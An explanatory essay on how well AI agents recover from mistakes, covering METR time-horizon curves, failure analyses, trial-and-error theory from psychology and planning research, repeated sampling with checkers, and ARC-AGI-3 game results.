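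In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a very simple model fitted METR's early results quite well. An agent has some constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount T, as in radioactive decay:

P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It succeeds at 80% of tasks that take 19 minutes, which is 0.32 times its half-life, and at 99% of tasks that take 52 seconds.

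We would expect a constant failure rate if a long task has many parts and failing any one of them ruins the whole. Agents may still recover from some errors, because an agent that repairs a fixed share of them also has a constant failure rate, just a lower one. But a constant rate gives no sign that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task and learn more about it. Ord noted that people's success rates fell more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

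Newer models fit this pattern less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes.

Both figures come from the curve that METR fits, which has the form

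P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. For Opus 4.5 it works out at about 0.58. The choice of curve matters most for very long tasks. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, or about 48 hours, this curve gives a 21% chance of success, whereas a constant failure rate gives 0.1%. METR had too few tasks of that length to show which is closer. A Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task, can also match Opus 4.5's two horizons, if the rate after four hours is about half the rate after one.

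A falling failure rate might mean that an agent that gets through the first hour understands the task well enough to correct later mistakes. But jaggedness could produce the same numbers even if the agent doesn't improve as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 20 hours on the other 60%. It would succeed at 81% of tasks that take 27 minutes and 51% of tasks that take 4 hours and 49 minutes, which is almost exactly Opus 4.5's result. The failure rate on each kind of task stays constant, but the combined rate falls because the tasks the agent is bad at account for most of the early failures.

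### What agents were doing when they failed

A success curve can't distinguish good recovery from a favourable mix of tasks, so it helps to look at individual runs. In March 2025 METR classified what went wrong in 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
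| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4's most common problem was repeating a failed action. The environment had already exposed the error, but the agent didn't try a different response. The problem almost disappeared with o1, which fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that reasoning makes a model less likely to continue a bad pattern.

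Half of o1's failures came from stopping too soon. Some of the shift may reflect the tasks rather than the model, because a stronger model fails on harder tasks. The samples are also small, and the categories overlap, since an agent may give up early because it can't think of another plan. Still, poor planning was the main cause of only 10 of the 63 failures, while 38 involved repeating something useless or giving up. Continuing to try different approaches would have addressed more of the failures than planning ahead better.

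### Longer horizons on forgiving tasks

Horizons have since grown quickly. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 5 hours and 20 minutes, slightly longer than its estimate on the older tasks. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024.

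In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

If failure rates are roughly constant, an increase in METR's time horizon from one hour to 27 means agents leave 1/27 as many errors uncorrected per hour of human work. Some of the gain may come from making fewer errors and some from repairing more of them. A model that went from repairing half its errors to repairing 95% would have a horizon ten times as long, even if it made errors at the same rate. METR's horizons don't separate these contributions, so their growth isn't evidence of better planning in particular.

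The exact lengths are uncertain. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

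A more basic objection is to the kind of task METR uses. Lee describes these tasks as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. METR acknowledged in 2025 that very few of them penalized a single mistake, partly because timing people on tasks that did would have cost more. A coding agent can edit a faulty program and run the tests again, but an agent that sends the wrong email to a customer cannot undo it.

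METR's tasks keep r high in the repair formula. Suppose an agent repairs 95% of its errors on such tasks but only half of them in a job where mistakes are harder to see or undo. Its horizon in that job would be a tenth as long, or 2.7 hours instead of 27. These repair rates are invented, but the calculation shows that a model could have very different horizons in two jobs even if it made errors equally often in both. METR also found in 2025 that agents did worse on its messier tasks, although they were improving on them at a similar pace.

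The November results included some tasks whose output is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can redo this kind of work repeatedly, but without a signal that one version is better than the last, it has little basis for stopping at a good one.

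### Success rates inside AI companies

If METR's tasks make recovery unusually easy, agents should do worse in ordinary work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that data from AI companies show that they do. According to him, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

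Naam compares these lengths with estimates extrapolated from general capability scores. Those estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The gap is smaller when compared with a measured result. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This comparison somewhat understates the gap because the models in use by October were newer.

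Part of the gap may come from whose work is timed. METR times programmers with general skills, and an expert who already knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR lists as four hours might therefore take a company's own researcher less than half an hour. Naam acknowledges this difference but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. That is true of the gaps based on extrapolated estimates, but the difference in speed could explain most of the gap based on METR's measured horizon.

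The data for the OpenAI figure come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report. The update gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers support Naam's claim about task length. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was well short of 27 hours. The evidence is more mixed on Naam's claim that progress is much slower than forecasts imply. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

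A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the midpoints of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are rough, because each month's curve rests on just two points and the 80% horizon is far outside the range they cover. But they suggest that Naam's slow growth at 80% and METR's fast growth at 50% may describe the same agents, as they did with Opus 4.5.

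Success also declines more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should fall to 21%, but agents managed 35%. Agents may recover from errors better than a constant rate implies, or researchers may delegate long tasks only when they look suitable. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the improvement since March.

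Success also varied with the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. A single horizon for the whole company therefore depends heavily on which tasks people delegate. Much of the work with low success rates is programming, so programming isn't always as forgiving as it is in METR's tests.

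Nobody has reported how often OpenAI's researchers would finish the tasks in the company data within the estimated time either, and some of the tasks may have been impossible or not worth finishing. A 46% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a person would have succeeded at the other 54%. Naam's adjustment accounts for some of this, but its size is a judgement.

At OpenAI, people did some of the repairs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a correction or a clarification of what the researcher wanted, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes the agents missed. TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can still contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

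## When trial and error works without a plan

An agent can get past a failure that it neither foresaw nor understands. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates with food outside. In some crates, pulling a loop of string opened the door, but the cat had no way of knowing this. It clawed, bit and squeezed at whatever it could reach until it happened to pull the loop. Over many repetitions, it gradually dropped the useless movements and got out much faster. Thorndike argued that the escape times would have fallen suddenly if the cats had understood the latch. In 1898 he proposed that when a response has a satisfying effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation. Psychologists call this the law of effect.

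A skill learned by trial and error can look like understanding. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a terrier that could open the garden gate, and a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have credited the dog with insight. Morgan had watched it learn the trick through a series of approximations. It is similarly hard to tell from a language model's moves whether it solved a sliding-tile puzzle through understanding or by trial and error.

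In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that adapted by trial and error alone. His homeostat consisted of four Royal Air Force bomb-control units wired together, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the others. The machine was stable when all four magnets stayed near the centre. If one swung too far, a switch changed that unit's wiring to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The switching continued until the magnets settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, the machine would usually find a new stable arrangement without any representation of what had changed. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations (25⁴), but enough of them were stable that the homeostat didn't have to try most of them.

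The psychologist Donald Campbell described such processes in 1960 as blind variation and selective retention. They need a source of different attempts, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones that work. "Blind" means that nothing indicates beforehand which attempt will succeed, so a person who tries every key on a ring in order is searching blindly, though not randomly. Campbell also argued that shortcuts such as eyesight, which lets an animal avoid a wall without bumping into it, are products of earlier blind search. Training has similarly strengthened whatever worked for a language model on other problems, so its attempts at a new task are better than blind, and it may need far fewer of them.

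The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between learning from results and testing ideas in the head, and described four kinds of creature, each more capable than the last. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, so only the species adapts, as badly adapted individuals die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, vary their behaviour and repeat what works, as Thorndike's cats did. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, are the first that can plan, because they try an action in an inner model of the world, where a bad idea can fail harmlessly. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrow tools and ideas from others. A coding agent that runs its program to see what happens learns as a Skinnerian creature does, which works well as long as no single mistake is fatal.

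### A champion planner that ignored chance

Planning researchers found out by accident how far a system can get without preparing for failure. In a probabilistic planning problem, an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. A robot arm may drop the block it is lifting, or a truck may arrive in the wrong city. Working out in advance what to do after every possible mishap quickly means considering an enormous number of situations. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that takes a much simpler approach.

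1. It replaces each action's possible outcomes with the single most likely one, which leaves an ordinary planning problem with no chance in it.
2. It uses FF, a fast conventional planning program, to find a plan.
3. It follows the plan until something unexpected happens.
4. It makes a new plan from wherever it has ended up, and continues.

FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, although most of the other entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Each program had 15 minutes to attempt a problem 30 times. On 12 of the 14 problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts. It failed on the other two mainly because FF took too long to find a plan.

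The program plans a complete route every time, so it isn't an example of pure trial and error, but it has no plan for what to do if the route fails. It didn't need one on these problems because mishaps only caused delays. It could pick up a dropped block, or drive a truck on from the wrong city.

Two problems about flat tyres show how much trial and error depends on being able to recover from failures. In the first, a car can take either of two routes to its destination, and any drive may cause a flat tyre. One route has spare tyres along the way, but a flat on the other ends the attempt. FF-Replan ignored the chance of a flat and reached the destination in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. The second problem is similar, except that the driver can call for roadside assistance at a cost, and FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts.

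Yoon and colleagues also tested a version that treats every possible outcome as an action the program can choose. On the problems from the 2006 competition, this version outperformed every official entrant overall, and it even did best in three of the five domains that had dead ends. Yoon and colleagues found that many of those problems didn't require much care to avoid the dead ends. They attributed their success partly to competition problems that didn't reflect the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and hoped that someone would soon beat their program.

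Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when a planner does worse by ignoring chance, and called such problems "probabilistically interesting". The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions. There must be more than one way to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it follows. At some point on the way, one action must also be more likely than another to lead to a dead end, even though the agent could still reach the goal after either.

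Thiébaux and Little's simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or can climb down without it and risk a fatal fall. Their code for the problem sets that risk at 40%. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome treats the climb as certain to succeed. Climbing takes one action and calling for help takes two, so the planner chooses the climb, and the person dies in 40% of attempts. Replanning can't help then, because a dead person can't carry out a new plan.

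One way to repair the method is to give each outcome a penalty of −ln(p), where p is its probability, so that less likely outcomes have larger penalties. The unaided climb then has a penalty of 0.51 and the call for help has none, so the planner calls. This still fails when a safe action has many possible results. Suppose a jump reaches the ground safely half the time and is otherwise fatal, while a slide always lands on one of three ledges with equal probability, each with stairs to the ground. The slide is always safe, but each route by it has a probability of at most one third, so the planner chooses the jump.

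The effect of dead ends on repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to a dead end with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of a dead end, an agent that keeps trying has an 83% chance of eventually succeeding. If the two chances are equal, this falls to 50%, and persistence cannot raise it. If the agent could recognize and avoid half of the dead ends in the first case, its chance of succeeding would rise to 91%.

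Yoon and colleagues tried something similar on a version of Blocksworld in which putting a block down can destroy what is under it. Before each real action, their program simulated every available action several times, used FF-Replan to finish each simulation, and compared the average results. This method looked only one step ahead, but it did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

### How much repetition can achieve

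If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Such an agent looks almost useless in a test that allows one attempt, but it could be quite reliable with 50 if it can tell when it has succeeded.

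The same 5% average would also result if half the tasks had a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half had none.

| Attempts per task | Every task has a 5% chance | Half have 10%, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The two cases are indistinguishable after one attempt per task and still fairly close after ten. By 50 attempts, the agent in the last column has solved nearly everything it can, so more attempts won't close the gap.

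A second method might solve the tasks that the first can't. Suppose it has a 10% chance per attempt on those tasks and none on the rest. An agent that divides its 50 attempts equally between the two methods solves about 93% of all tasks. The agent needs to have both methods and try each enough times, but it doesn't have to predict which tasks the first method will fail on or work out why it failed.

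Whether repeated attempts can overcome a weakness depends partly on whether the model has a low chance of success or none. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested had no family of easy questions that they always failed, so their remaining weaknesses on those questions look more like unreliability than complete gaps. However, success on one version of a question doesn't guarantee that repeated attempts at another will succeed.

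### Feedback along the way

Trial and error also works much faster if feedback shows when an attempt is partly right. Suppose a lock opens after ten correct moves in order, with four choices for each move, giving 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the lock gives no sign until the end, a person who never repeats a combination needs about 524,000 tries on average. If it clicks after each correct move, the person needs at most four tries per move, or 40 in total, and 25 on average.

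Memory also helps, but less than the clicks do. A person who kept forgetting which choices they had tried would need 40 moves on average with the clicks, and about a million full combinations without them. The effect of a wrong move matters too. If it sent the lock back to the start, the person would have to re-enter the correct moves found so far, and the maximum would rise from 40 moves to 175. If a wrong move jammed the lock for good, the clicks wouldn't help, because the person would have to guess all ten moves correctly on the first try.

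The signal also has to reflect real progress. In the Blocksworld problem with three blocks, a click for each completed part of the goal would mislead the agent by rewarding it for placing A on B too early.

Whitehead (1991) derived a more general version of this result for Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a score for every action in every state and usually takes the action with the highest score. In his analysis, all the scores start at zero and the agent earns a reward only at the goal, so it wanders at random until it first gets there. If a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the search takes exponentially longer as the space gets deeper. Whitehead thought many interesting problems met this condition. For example, a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will usually do something useless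 or make matters worse.

Even a slight bias away from the goal can make trial and error very slow. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from its goal, and 55% of the available moves lead away from the goal and 45% towards it. In Whitehead's model, the agent takes about 2,500 moves on average to reach the goal if it can never be more than 20 steps away, and about 146,000 if it can be up to 40 steps away.

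If a critic comments on every move and the agent can undo the bad ones, each step of progress takes 2.22 tries on average. Of these, 1.22 are wrong, and each wrong try takes another move to undo. The ten steps then take about 34 moves, no matter how large the space is. Occasional comments help less, but Whitehead proved that even infrequent feedback keeps the number of moves from growing exponentially. He also showed that an agent with a critic can start over after a fixed number of moves instead of undoing them. A coding agent has a rough equivalent of both the critic and the undo when it can run tests after each change and restore an earlier version of the code.

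Without a critic, the agent can still do much better by keeping track of its failures. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) studied a version of Q-learning that subtracts one point for every action. Each time an action fails to reach the goal, its score tends to fall, so actions the agent has tried less often start to look better. Even in the worst case, the number of steps this agent needs to reach the goal grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states, although it never predicts where an action will lead. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved that changing the initial scores can also avoid the exponential search. The search in Whitehead's analysis was therefore slow more because the agent lacked useful memory than because it lacked a plan.

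Koenig and Simmons also asked what a map would add. An agent that remembers where each action led can plan the shortest path back to something it hasn't tried. In one of their examples, with 101 states, an agent without a map can need 62,475 steps to reach the goal, while one with a map never needs more than 3,974. In another example, neither has an advantage in the worst case, and any agent that starts without knowing the effects of its actions can need 171,700 steps. A map covers only the places the agent has already explored, so planning with it can save the agent from retracing its steps but can't tell it where the goal is. (A graph-search program for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar record of visited states.)

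These guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption rules out dead ends, so the guarantees don't apply to the person on the roof.

### Repeated attempts by language models

The simplest way to use trial and error with a language model is to ask it the same question many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is correct.

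To estimate coverage for k attempts, they generated a larger number N, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, three chosen at random include a correct one 53% of the time.

On SWE-bench Lite, another set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt. With 250 attempts per problem, it solved 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Trying a weaker model several times could also cost less than trying a stronger one once. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the problems, while one attempt with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%.

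But if every problem had the same 15.9% chance per attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them, and 20 would have solved 97%. The much slower rise shows that the chances varied widely between problems, with many close to zero, as in the last column of the table above. Brown and colleagues found in several tests that coverage rose by similar amounts each time they multiplied the number of attempts by the same factor. The model solves the easier problems first, so each further gain takes more attempts than the last.

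Repeated attempts did not solve every problem. Brown and colleagues tested eight small models from the Pythia family on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia had seen less code in training. Ten thousand failures can't prove that the chance of success is zero, but for an agent with a realistic budget, a chance that small is hardly different from zero.

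These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that repeated attempts require a way to recognize a correct answer. The 250 attempts at each software repair were useful because the benchmark's tests could identify a working one. An agent that repairs a new fault may have to write its own tests, and it may build the same misunderstanding of the fault into both the tests and the repair.

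Brown and colleagues tested three common ways to choose an answer without such a checker. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition-style mathematics problems and selected one answer from its many attempts by three methods: taking the most common answer, using a reward model (a second network that scores answers), and combining the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote misses a correct answer when it appears in only a few attempts.

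The same limit applies to an agent that reads a photographed clock ten times and takes the most common reading. Suppose its accuracy across many clocks is 50%. If it reads each clock correctly half the time and its mistakes are scattered, the vote will usually be right. Voting won't help if the agent always reads half the clocks correctly and gives the same wrong reading for each of the others every time.

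Automatic checkers make mistakes as well. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could examine rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Wrongly rejecting good answers wastes attempts, but wrongly accepting bad ones is worse for an agent that stops at the first success. If a share p of attempts are right, and the checker passes every right attempt and a share a of the wrong ones, the first attempt to pass is right with probability

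p / (p + (1 − p)a)

When p, the chance that an attempt is right, is 1% and a checker passes only 1% of wrong attempts, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it passes 10% of wrong attempts, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that one passes, but they don't make the first one that passes more likely to be right, so tasks that are harder for the model need a more accurate checker.

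### Conditions for recovering without foresight

Trial and error can substitute for foresight when an agent can tell that it failed, remembers what it has tried, and can make attempts that differ enough from one another, use few resources, and can be undone. A programming agent with good tests and version control meets most of these conditions. An agent that sets prices for a real company meets fewer, because it may wait months to see a result and can't tell what would have happened at another price.

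Whether trial and error is worthwhile depends on the chance of success as well as what each attempt requires. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 20 attempts when p is 5%. If a success is worth $100, that is a good bargain at 50 cents an attempt, but not if a researcher has to spend an hour checking each one. A model that can generate ideas for almost nothing may therefore gain little from trial and error if people have to judge every idea.

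Variety is harder to measure. Brown and colleagues gave the model the same instructions each time and relied on randomness in its choice of words to produce different answers. They suggested adding other sources of variety. AlphaCode, an earlier system for competitive programming, had done this by changing the information attached to each request. Without such additions, a model may produce hundreds of attempts that share the same mistaken idea, or that differ only in a few settings, as most of GPT-5.5's attempts did in METR's NanoGPT test. Deciding to try a different kind of approach takes some high-level planning, but it is easier than choosing the right approach in advance because the agent can try again if it is wrong.

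Independent attempts also make no use of what earlier ones revealed. Brown and colleagues kept every attempt separate, and noted that letting a model see its previous attempts and the feedback on them might help. But a false record of failure can be worse than none, because it rules out the attempt that would correct it. In one of Hu's Pokémon runs, a small model wrongly concluded from a note that it couldn't move. Koenig and Simmons' agent avoids this problem because a failed action loses points but stays available, and the agent returns to it when the alternatives look worse.

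Reversibility is often the easiest condition for a developer to change. The tyre problem became easy for FF-Replan once the driver could call for help, even though the planner itself had not improved. A harness can likewise make mistakes reversible by letting an agent work on a copy of a database, or by holding the agent's emails for an hour so that someone can withdraw them. If nobody can reverse an action, the agent, another program or a person who has to approve the action still needs to predict its effects beforehand. This is much less work than predicting everything that might go wrong, but mistakes can't be undone, and an agent may not know which of its actions are irreversible.

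## What happened when models had to learn unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, is the closest direct test of whether models can recover from mistakes they didn't foresee. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by acting, and drop wrong ideas along the way. The best models scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026 and reached 100% in November.

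### Rules and goals found by acting

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The only feedback is the changing picture and, when the player finishes a level, the appearance of the next one. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, so that prior knowledge would help little.

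Later levels build on earlier ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a game called ls20. In its first level, the player has to change the shape of a key so that it opens the exit. The second level adds pellets that allow more moves, and in the third the player also has to change the key's colour.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the model takes a actions, the model earns

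(h / a)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. On a level that takes people 10 actions, a model earns 25% if it takes 20 and 1% if it takes 100. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves is free. The benchmark therefore allows trial and error but makes it expensive, and it rewards a model for working out the result of a move without making it.

In official tests, a run ends when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow solution would earn at most 4%. But the model also can't attempt the later levels, which it might have solved quickly once it understood the game.

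Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When it says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

### A program that searched without understanding

In December 2025 Rudakov and colleagues showed how far a program can get by keeping careful records, with no training and no language model. They used a preview version with six games and 52 levels.

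1. It divides the picture into patches of a single colour and ranks them by how likely they are to be something the player can click.
2. It treats each distinct picture as a separate state and records where every action led.
3. If the current state has a promising action it hasn't tried, it picks one at random.
4. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one. When no promising actions are left anywhere, it moves on to less promising ones.

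In runs of up to eight hours, the program solved a median of 30 levels. Rudakov and colleagues also limited it to 4,000 actions per game to compare it with the best language-model entry in the preview contest, an agent that used GPT-4.1 to write Python code. With this limit, the program solved ten levels of the three private games. The GPT-4.1 agent solved five, and an agent that acted at random solved six.

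Such a program can get stuck if it doesn't record its failures. The version that Rudakov and colleagues submitted to the contest didn't mark an action as tried if the action restarted the level. The program could then keep choosing that action, because it was always the nearest one not marked as tried. This version solved 12 private levels, compared with a median of 16 after the bug was fixed.

The program would do far worse under the full benchmark's scoring. It took a median of 69,000 actions to solve the sixth level of a game called vc33, a level that needs about 50 according to the foundation's paper. If the level is the same in both versions, that solution would earn about 0.00005%, and an official test would have stopped the program after 250 actions. The program solved some early levels in under 50 actions, so it wouldn't score zero. But it never infers the goal, so the best it can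 do is try actions in a sensible order. It also relies on each action having the same effect whenever the game is in the same state, and would fail if the effects depended on chance or hidden information.

### From under 1% to 100%

Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, which the foundation doesn't publish but exposes to companies' models during testing. The table combines figures from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

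| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

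Many smaller or cheaper models were still near the bottom in the autumn. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, Inkling 2 Small 2.6% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.8%, although it solved 94.5% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% of the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. So it could often infer a rule from examples it was given, but it seems to have been much worse at producing its own examples by acting.

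Some of the jumps in the table come from changes in testing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which are often compared, come from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the harness that produced Sol's 7.8%. *Results* doesn't separate the two harnesses, so the scores from September onwards are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

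### Correct observations and wrong theories

Earlier in the year, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

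The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and the key that applied the paint by its sixth. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container first and then dip it.

Models also mistook games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 took ls20, the game with the key, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It then used its actions to test ideas that would have made sense in Breakout. The designers had tried to make prior knowledge useless, but it sometimes hindered these models.

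The remaining failure was winning a level for the wrong reason. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, and Opus 4.7 kept to its theory and never recovered. An agent learning by trial and error can draw a false rule from a lucky win like this unless it checks why it won, and nothing in the game prompts it to check.

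The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Its explanations came from a separate test setup because its reasoning wasn't visible in the official one. This makes the comparison between the two models less reliable than the individual examples.

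GPT-5.5 did far better on the public games with other software around it, even though these failures look like poor reasoning. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it scored 24.0% with a file system and the ability to run code, and 41.2% when it also had a complete log of the game. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, and GPT-5.5 may have seen material about them in training because it came out after their release. Still, a model that scores 41% on such games can't be generally incapable of turning observations into a plan.

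### Lost memory or weak planning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble was forgetting. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A picture of the grid takes 4,096 characters, so at most 42 pictures fit.

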